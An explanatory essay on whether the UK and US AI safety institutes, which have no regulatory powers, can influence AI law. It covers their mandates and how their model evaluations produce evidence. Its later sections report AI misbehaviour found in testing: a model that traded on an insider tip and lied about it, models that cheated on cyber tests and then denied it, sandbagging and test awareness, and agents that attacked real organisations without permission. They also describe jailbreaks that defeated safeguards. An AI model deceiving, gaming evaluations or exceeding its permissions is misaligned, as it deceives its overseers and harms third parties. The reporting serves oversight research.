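# Can AI safety institutes without regulatory powers shape AI regulation?

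## What the institutes are and what a regulator can do that they cannot

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. These are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or the US centre), which is part of the Commerce Department. Both look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The UK institute also tests the safeguards that companies build to prevent such help. Neither body can make a rule, fine a company or keep a model off the market.

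AI safety institutes cannot order anyone to do anything, but they might still influence the law. Ministers and legislators who want to regulate AI have to learn from someone what the models can do, and few other people in government are equipped to find out. However, every step from a test to a law is optional. A company can refuse to give an institute access, and a minister can ignore an alarming result. By the autumn of 2026 this had become a practical problem in London. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

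### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes its definition from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. That definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Many cheap models would now meet the November 2023 standard, so anyone writing the idea into a statute needs a different threshold.

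An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The AI Security Institute's list of questions includes how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks, and whether they can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. A finding is a claim that the testers are willing to make based on such tests, with their uncertainty stated.

A technical standard is an agreed written method or requirement, such as how to run a certain test or what to record during it. Companies can ignore it until a law or contract obliges them to follow it.

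A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or apply rules, demand information, and punish or stop violations. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives the example of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the results, and then prescribes national safety standards. The British and American governments have each set up an organisation to test AI, but not to write the rules for it.

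### Five powers

Regulators vary widely, but most have some version of the five powers in this table. The last column shows the European Union's AI Office, which both tests models and enforces a law.

| Power | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set binding rules | No. It advises government. | No. It helps industry write voluntary standards. | In part. EU legislators wrote the AI Act; the Office draws up codes of practice under it. |
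| Demand information | No. It asks. | No. It signs voluntary agreements. | Yes |
| Inspect a model | Only if the developer agrees, or if anyone can download the model | Same as the UK institute | Yes |
| Punish | No | No | Yes, by fines |
| Stop a product | No | No | Yes |

The two columns of "no" are uncontroversial. Araujo and colleagues treat the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes both the US centre's agreements with developers and the standards it helps to write as "voluntary".

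The inspection row needs a qualification for open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters, so a tester needs nobody's permission. NIST records that the US centre evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the centre later assessed another, GLM-5.2. The power in the table's bottom row is also less useful for open-weight models, because a regulator can forbid a company to keep distributing one but cannot recall the copies people already have.

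It also matters whether another body in the country holds the powers the institute lacks, because that body could act on the institute's findings. In Britain, it seems that mostly nobody holds those powers over frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November, lists ten gaps in how the country handles AI risk, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop. Britain does have regulators for particular industries, and ministers have preferred to leave AI to them. In April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that regulation of most AI systems should happen in the settings where people use them, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That arrangement suits a medical device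 that contains AI, but it is less clear which industry's regulator would deal with a general-purpose model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use.

The institutes may still know as much as a regulator would. The table describes only legal powers, and a company that cooperates willingly may show a tester more than one that is answering a legal demand through its lawyers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests that it had no power to require.

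### The UK institute

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023, with about £100 million, to concentrate the state's work on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute to mark a focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crime.

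The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke the department up. According to the UK government's July 2026 fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive overall AI strategy. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is a security adviser to the taskforce. On paper, the institute's test results can now reach the people who decide policy in few steps.

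*Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an Institute for Government comment by Dunlop, calls the break-up of DSIT a mistake. The minister for AI used to be supported by one department and now has responsibilities split between two, while science and digital government have moved elsewhere. Dunlop worries about coordination across all technology policy, and the institute may well lose least from the change. But a finding about AI and online fraud, for example, now has to pass through more departments before it reaches everyone who might use it.

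The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff with backgrounds in AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. It also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

### The US centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The renamed centre stayed inside NIST.

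The centre's third name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order covers agencies' websites, reports and policy documents, and it defines the new term to mean exactly what US law already meant by the old one. The centre's title therefore does not imply that it deals with machines cleverer than people, which is what "superintelligence" means elsewhere. The exact date of the renaming is unclear, but the new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

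An administration could do all this by announcement because Congress had not written the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, advanced by a House committee in June 2026, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A body without a statute has little protection if the government loses interest in its findings.

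The US centre is also small. In November 2026, the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget and the same as in 2024/25, when the centre tested far weaker models. The UK institute can award more in grants to outside researchers than the US centre is allocated in a year. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the US centre in October 2024. People have left since then, and no current headcount is public.

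The mismatch between testing budgets and legal power makes it harder to turn findings into rules. Britain spends far more on testing than the United States does, but most of the leading developers are American companies, so American law has the most power over them. British law can easily reach far fewer frontier developers.

### The EU AI Office and the others

The European Union's AI Office both evaluates AI models and enforces the EU's AI Act. It is part of the European Commission and opened in 2024, after the Act was passed. The Office has a unit for AI safety, tests general-purpose models much as the British and American bodies do, and attends their international meetings. Under the Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of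 a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG, found that the Office was the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers and that the national institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it". CFG was not sure that the European design was better. It thought companies might be slower to trust a tester that could also punish them, and it noted that the Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch. The British taskforce had already recruited prominent researchers when it published its first progress report after 81 days. This evidence is thin because it covers only the first few months of hiring, but it does show that a legal right to examine models is of little use to a regulator until it has hired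 people who know how to examine them.

Other governments have mostly copied the British model. Japan set up an institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and Canada and France followed with their own bodies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides the UK with such an organisation.

### The route from a test to a rule

Suppose a developer has a new model that might be able to break into corporate networks unaided. For a test of that model to lead to a binding rule, roughly the following has to happen.

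1. Access. The developer lets the institute use the model, ideally before release and with some safeguards switched off. For an open-weight model the testers can simply download it.
2. Test. Staff set the model tasks, such as attacking a practice network, and work to bring out the most it can do.
3. Finding. The institute decides what it is prepared to claim, how confidently, and to whom: the developer, ministers, or the public.
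4. Somebody else takes the finding up, in one of three ways.
   - As advice. Ministers or legislators hear it and decide whether to propose a law. Narayan described the UK institute's job in these terms, as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.
   - As a standard. The method behind the test becomes a written document that others can follow. NIST has a draft of this sort out for public comment until 22 February 2027, on how to evaluate "uplift", meaning the extra ability that an AI system gives a person.
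   - As grounds for a regulator's decision. A body that already has legal powers relies on the finding when it uses them. In the EU the tester and the regulator can be the same office. In Britain and the United States the finding has to travel to another organisation, if a suitable one exists.
5. Rule. A legislature passes a statute, a regulator issues a requirement under an existing one, or a law cites the standard and so makes it compulsory. A contract can do a similar job on a smaller scale. The US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI systems, and a buyer can make a test a condition of sale without waiting for Congress.

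## What the UK and US institutes said about regulation

Official documents set out the purpose of each institute's test results. In reading them, it helps to distinguish between informing policy and bringing about regulation. If a minister studies a finding and decides to leave the law as it is, the institute has achieved the first aim but not the second. Officials often choose words that could cover either aim, mainly "governance", which includes voluntary commitments and companies' own procedures as well as law.

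Ministers or their departments wrote most of these texts, so the texts mainly show what governments wanted from the institutes. The institutes' staff may want something else. British civil servants do not campaign publicly for new laws, so the UK institute would probably avoid calling for a new law on its own pages even if all its staff thought Britain needed one.

### The British founding paper

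The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament on the second day of the Bletchley summit, states, "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." The technology secretary used almost the same words in a letter to a House of Lords committee the same day, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023).

Although the institute "will not determine" regulation, the UK government clearly wanted it to have some influence. Testing would give the government a better understanding of advanced AI, which "will then inform our regulatory framework". The institute would also supply "foundational insights to our governance regime" and help Britain to regulate in an "evidence-based, proportionate" way. Ministers assumed that Britain would regulate AI somehow and wanted to do it well, but a finding that some risk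 was small would have served that purpose as well as a finding that it was large. The framework was the white paper of earlier that year, which left AI to existing regulators, so informing it did not imply a new law for frontier models.

The institute would share its findings, as "appropriate", with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. Inside government, it would work with the Central AI Risk Function, a new risk team in the science department, to pass on news about frontier AI.

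The government also thought the institute might build tools for regulators, including methods to check whether a company was complying with the rules of the UK or other countries. This work has a more direct connection to law, because a regulator can use such a tool without having to persuade a minister. But the UK had no rules for frontier models against which a regulator could check compliance.

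The UK institute's formal mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Governments give intelligence services a similar task, and the institute could achieve its mission without any new laws. The institute was also to provide the secretariat for an international report on the science of AI safety, which ministers limited to summarising research, without making regulatory recommendations.

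### What the UK institute refused to certify

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations. It said it would not call any system "safe" and was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". It gave developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy".

These refusals limit how a law could use the institute's work. Legislators could not simply forbid companies to sell a model until the institute had approved it, because the institute does not approve models. It has a good scientific reason to refuse, since a test can show that a model is able to break into a practice network but not that it is unable to. When a model fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompts. The government conceded in the founding paper that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do, or prove that safeguards work.

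The institute did offer to act as "an early warning system for concerning risks". So a bad result can give a minister a reason to propose a law, or a regulator a reason to investigate, though a good result cannot give a company permission to do anything.

The AI Safety Institute also called itself a "secondary check" and a "supplementary layer of oversight". The main layer was testing by the developers themselves, for which the government held them responsible, although Britain had no law on frontier models to back this up. In most regulated industries, state inspectors would be the main layer. The institute kept its methods confidential so that developers could not game the tests, and it planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results. Members of Parliament would therefore see less than ministers or the companies did.

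Informing people can also come close to persuading them. The institute's early work included demonstrations for the politicians, officials and company staff at Bletchley, which it said were not meant as robust research. In one, built by the safety group Apollo Research, a language model managed a share portfolio for an imaginary company in trouble, and a simulated colleague gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked about inside information. The institute warned that this single example did not show how often a model would do this in real use. Still, the demonstration seems better designed to worry ministers than to help them write rules.

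### The 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute's evidence would "help policymakers to keep the country safe". The aim of informing policy remained after the change of governing party, but the references to a regulatory framework and a governance regime were gone.

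The institute's one remaining link to law was to criminal law. It would set up a team with the Home office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse. The UK government said this would support its plan to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images. This is a case of an institute's research serving a proposed law, but the law is about possessing a specialised tool. It does not require the developer of a general-purpose model to test the model or show anyone the results.

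Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier documents. The founding paper listed discrimination and biased outputs among the first things to evaluate. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute described a test in which a language model gave careers advice to imaginary teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. Kyle was right that bias had never been the institute's main subject, but it had been one of its subjects, and other parts of his department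 would now deal with it.

The change matters for regulation because Britain already has discrimination law and a public body that enforces it, so the institute could in principle take a finding about bias straight to people with legal powers. There is no obvious regulator to receive a finding that a model helps with biological weapons, and a new statute is more likely to be needed before anyone can make the developer act on it. By concentrating on security, the government had the institute work on the subjects where the effect of its findings depends most on ministers' willingness to legislate.

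### The UK institute's present mission

The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now gives the institute's mission as "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". On its own website, the institute says it does this "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". It also develops and tests ways to reduce risks, and in October 2026 it published a paper on best practice.

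The strongest wording is on the AI Security Institute's home page, where the institute says its research is meant "to enable advanced AI governance" and that it works with others "to shape global policymaking". Shaping policy is more ambitious than informing it, and presumably means getting governments to change what they do. But a government can change its policy without regulating, for example by buying different software or strengthening its own networks, and the institute has not said that it wants binding rules.

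The institute's mission refers to "governments" in the plural, so the institute also fulfils it if another country legislates based on British findings. Kyle had promised to share the institute's research with allies, and informing allied policymakers is now part of its regular work. Foreign governments could turn out to be its more important audience, because British law can easily reach only a few frontier developers.

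### The American plan of 2023

American officials started out much closer to regulation. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which sets out how technical guidance could lead to legal duties.

Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", including guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). The guidelines were voluntary, but Biden also told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents certain powers over industry. At first the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly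 on biological data. The companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication.

A voluntary guideline was therefore to be the standard for test results that companies had to report. The order gave the government a legal right to those results, which the British institute has never had. It did not require companies to pass the test or stop them from releasing a model that did badly.

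Biden went further for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. He gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to build NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks into safety guidelines for the operators. The White House then had another 240 days to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", by regulation or other means. Biden therefore intended to bring about regulation, and the steps towards a mandate were due in late December 2024, about four weeks before he left office.

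Biden gave these tasks to NIST and other agencies. Two days later, on a visit to Britain, Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would write technical guidance for use by "regulators considering rulemaking and enforcement". No British document about the UK institute comes as close to saying that the institute's work should lead to rules.

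However, Harris's examples of what regulators might act on were labelling AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. Dangerous capabilities appear in the previous sentence of the announcement, which gives the institute the job of producing guidelines, benchmarks and best practices and does not mention regulators. The list of examples was open-ended, so officials had not necessarily ruled out regulating dangerous models. But the wording suggests they found it easier to imagine guidance becoming rules in fields where agencies were already doing some enforcement.

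The U.S. Department of Commerce put more weight on standards than on rules. Its *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would "facilitate the development of standards" for the safety, security and testing of models, and support the department's duties under Biden's order. Its May 2024 description, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, no longer mentioned regulators. It gave the institute three goals, which were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the organisations working on it. The institute would pursue these through tests, guidelines and research, with industry, civil society and foreign institutes as partners. Raimondo hoped "the rules of the road on AI" would come from societies that uphold human rights, but she did not give the institute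 a part in writing rules.

### Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025. In another order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to look for anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to "suspend, revise, or rescind" it. The institute survived, but it had lost the order that served as the legal starting point for turning its guidance into compulsory reports and mandates.

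Howard Lutnick gave the US institute its new purpose on 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", a passage quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd charge to make against the institute, because it had never had the power to limit innovators.

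In an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick wanted the renamed centre to hold AI systems to national security standards while freeing companies from standards. The contradiction is probably more in the wording than in the policy, since Lutnick seems to have used "standards" both for the rules he disliked and for the technical criteria he wanted to keep. He was content for the government to measure dangerous capabilities as long as nobody used the measurements to restrict American companies.

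The centre was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research, and its agreements and standards would be voluntary. Its tests would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. The body's guidance had once been meant for regulators, but Lutnick now told it to represent the United States abroad and guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. With that instruction, Lutnick took a position on regulation opposite to the one Harris had taken in 2023.

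The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre a longer list of tasks. It was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with their developers, and to look for back doors and other weaknesses in adversaries' systems. It was to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and publish the results where appropriate. It was also to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they had learned about building evaluations.

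The plan was generally hostile to new AI rules, but it kept some connection between testing and law. NIST and the centre were to publish guidance to help federal agencies evaluate their own AI systems, including for compliance with existing law. The White House also suggested that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This leaves one route from a finding to a legal decision, at least on paper, because a regulator could rely on a good test without action by Congress. As in Britain, this route is less useful for general-purpose models, which don't belong to any single industry.

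The centre's third name, given in the autumn of 2026, adds little. Trump's order on vocabulary gave no separate reason for the change. NIST had updated its general page on AI by the day after he signed the order. On the page, titled *Super intelligence*, NIST describes its work as research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices, which would also have been a fair description in 2023.

### How far the two aims diverged

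The table sets out what each government said its institute was for.

| Occasion | Who was to use the work | Output | Relation to law | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK founding, November 2023 | Ministers, regulators, companies, allies, the public | Evaluations, research, tools for checking compliance | Informs the regulatory framework but does not determine it | Inform |
| UK approach to evaluations, February 2024 | Governments and developers; the public in part | Test results, with no verdict of "safe" | An extra layer of oversight | Inform |
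| UK renaming, February 2025 | Ministers, security bodies, the Home Office, allies | Evidence on serious security risks | Supports a planned criminal offence; no duties on frontier developers | Inform |
| UK mission, 2026 | British and allied governments | Scientific understanding, tested safeguards | "Governance", with no law named | Inform, and shape policy |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Commerce Department, infrastructure regulators | NIST guidelines, companies' test results | Compulsory reports; steps towards mandatory guidelines | Regulate, in part |
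| US founding, November 2023 | Regulators, among others | Technical guidance, evaluations | Guidance for "rulemaking and enforcement" | Support regulation |
| US strategic vision, May 2024 | Industry, civil society, allied institutes | Tests, guidelines, research | None claimed in the department's announcement | Improve practice |
| Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Industry, federal agencies | Evaluations, voluntary standards | Opposes burdensome foreign rules | Serve industry and security |
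| US Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal agencies, developers | Evaluations, guidance | Helps to apply existing law | Inform, without new rules |

The UK institute's aims hardly changed under three prime ministers, partly because they were modest. A government can use an institute whose job is to inform whether or not it wants a frontier AI law. The US institute's aims were bolder and lasted about fifteen months. Biden's officials had tied technical guidance to legal duties through an executive order, which the next president could revoke with his signature.

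The two governments still agree on much of the practical work. Both want tests for cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and both test foreign models. A British finding that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen would interest the American centre and the British government equally.

The two institutes would disagree about what to do next. The UK institute tells allied governments about the dangers of frontier models so that they can protect their citizens. Some of those governments may decide that this requires binding rules, and most of the companies the rules would cover are American. If Britain passed such a law based on its institute's evidence, and Washington thought the law burdensome, the US centre's 2025 instructions would require it to oppose a law that its own testing partner's work had supported.

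## How a model test becomes evidence

A quick evaluation of a frontier model takes a few days and a thorough one takes several weeks, but testers make many of the important decisions before they see the model. They choose a harm, work out how it could come about, and write tasks to stand in for it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes this procedure, which has changed far less since then than the models have. A minister who reads only the headline result can be misled by choices made at any of these steps.

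### Choosing a harm and a route to it

The UK institute concentrates on harms that could be very large and about which government has special knowledge, so its tests do not cover every danger. A harm may be left out because it is small, but also because another body studies it or because nobody has found a way to test for it.

The testers then build a risk model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they lack now, and how an AI system could supply it. If the worry is amateurs, the questions put to the AI system should sound like an amateur's, and testers can take them from recordings of novices using AI. Without such work, AISI wrote, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks".

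An AI model's test score can rise without the danger rising. If the people who want to build a weapon mostly lack materials, a model that explains the science better will not help them much. Members of Parliament often cannot check this reasoning, because a detailed risk model tends to contain secret information about real attackers.

### Tasks that stand in for the harm

Asking volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen would be an irresponsible way to test whether a chatbot helps, so testers use proxies, which are safer tasks that need some of the same abilities. The cheapest proxies are sets of questions that a computer can mark. More realistic ones include simulated networks for a model to attack and uplift studies, which compare people doing a task with AI to people doing it with existing tools such as internet search.

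AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In one test of uplift in biology, people without a scientific background wrote protocols (laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for those who used frontier models than for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

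A group with 4.7 times the odds of success is less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply about 34% in the AI group. If 50% had, it would imply about 82%.

Either way, the models clearly helped with the task. However, carrying out instructions takes equipment, materials and practical skill as well as the instructions themselves. AISI partly addressed this gap by having some AI-written protocols tried in a real laboratory. It also said that novices with access to a language model had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, though it had not yet published most of that work.

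The proxy problem is worse for self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 related tasks, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. These rates don't measure a model's chance of escaping, because the tasks were simplified versions of separate steps, and to escape, a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The models were better at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves and staying in place.

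### Getting the best out of a model

Testers next try to bring out the most the model can do, a process called elicitation. They refine their prompts, give the model software tools, and sometimes train it further. They also try to test it without its safeguards, ideally using a special version that the developer agrees to supply.

A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools or a bigger budget. A failed task therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the institute is right not to call any system safe.

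The way a model is tested can make a large difference to its results. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a single model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit on computing power changes how hard a task agents can solve and how fast the frontier seems to move. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A conclusion in April that AI could not complete the task would have been disproved within about a month.

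Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack one time in twenty, and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, so the testers may well report that the model never succeeded. An attacker who tries fifty times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

A policymaker can also overestimate what the public version of a model will do when asked, because tests without safeguards measure what the model is able to do, which may be much more. AISI tests the safeguards separately by looking for "universal jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. One model's defences against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes to defeat, using a publicly known weakness, while those of another model released six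 months later took more than seven hours. Safeguards can therefore slow attackers by very different amounts, and a law that only required a company to have safeguards would not account for most of that difference.

### Comparing and counting

A score means little until testers compare it with something. AISI reported that models beat PhD biologists by up to 60% on its open-ended biology questions. The biologists scored 38%, so the best model scored about 61%. This lead on a hard written test does not show that the models would outperform biologists in the laboratory.

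A model's score also depends on the statistic used. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes "Pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, its expected score is 20% with one attempt per task and 67% with five. Both figures are correct, but the first is more relevant to a company that wants reliable work, and the second to an attacker who can keep trying.

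The testers then estimate their uncertainty. For most results in the Trends Report, AISI ran each task ten times and calculated its success rate. It then divided the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. With 70 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be about five percentage points.

The error bar shows roughly how much the average could have differed if the institute had written another 70 tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for the possibility that such tasks are a poor proxy for the capability being tested, or that the testers failed to elicit the model's full ability, which are often bigger doubts.

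### Models that recognise the test, and models that cheat

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly, and found no model reasoning openly about it. The search would have missed any model that underperformed without writing down its reasons. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent that identified the institute by name from inside an isolated test environment.

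Reassuring results lose the most value as evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves honestly in the test may not be honest elsewhere, and one that fails at a dangerous task may have been holding back. Success at a dangerous task loses less value, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network.

But the model might cheat, and undetected cheating would make it look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, examined cyber tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters. Every model sometimes tried to find it in ways the rules did not allow, such as searching the internet for the answer. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the testers asked afterwards, the models often did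 not admit it.

For that reason the institute's staff read transcripts before publishing a result, and they believe no successful cheating has got into their published figures. Successes are easier to check than failures. A person can inspect what the model did step by step in either case, but the transcript of a failure doesn't show what the model would have done with better tools or a stronger inclination to try.

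Tests can also reveal behaviour nobody set out to measure. In 2026 AISI disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later studied why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued such an attack. The episode is direct evidence of how models behave, but it does not show how often they behave that way.

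### Writing the finding

Before testing begins, AISI drafts its reports, including the kinds of headline claim it expects to make, so that staff don't have to set their standards in the last days before a model's release. A good finding states which version of the model staff tested, under what conditions, and how many times.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run and without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zero Energy had stronger security than the network that Mythos Preview was first to defeat in April, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and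 that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is impressive, but the true success rate could still be as low as about 78% (at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent). The test conditions are a bigger limitation. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 also reported.

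A minister could fairly conclude that these models, without their safeguards, can get through a reasonably well-secured network on their own if nobody is actively defending it, but not that anyone with a ChatGPT account can now break into a bank. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, responded by warning that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

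Findings also go out of date. The Trends Report said the length of cyber tasks a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound. By February 2026 the institute's estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A minister planning around the first figure would have expected task length to grow about threefold in a year, but the second implies nearly sixfold growth.

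### Open-weight models and an 18-month rule

In July 2026 the UK's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which examines how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, whose parameters the developers keep private. The comparison matters a good deal for the timing of regulation.

The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. They also tested the models on simulated networks. One of these tests was a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs at this attack.

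On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The institute therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regarded the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

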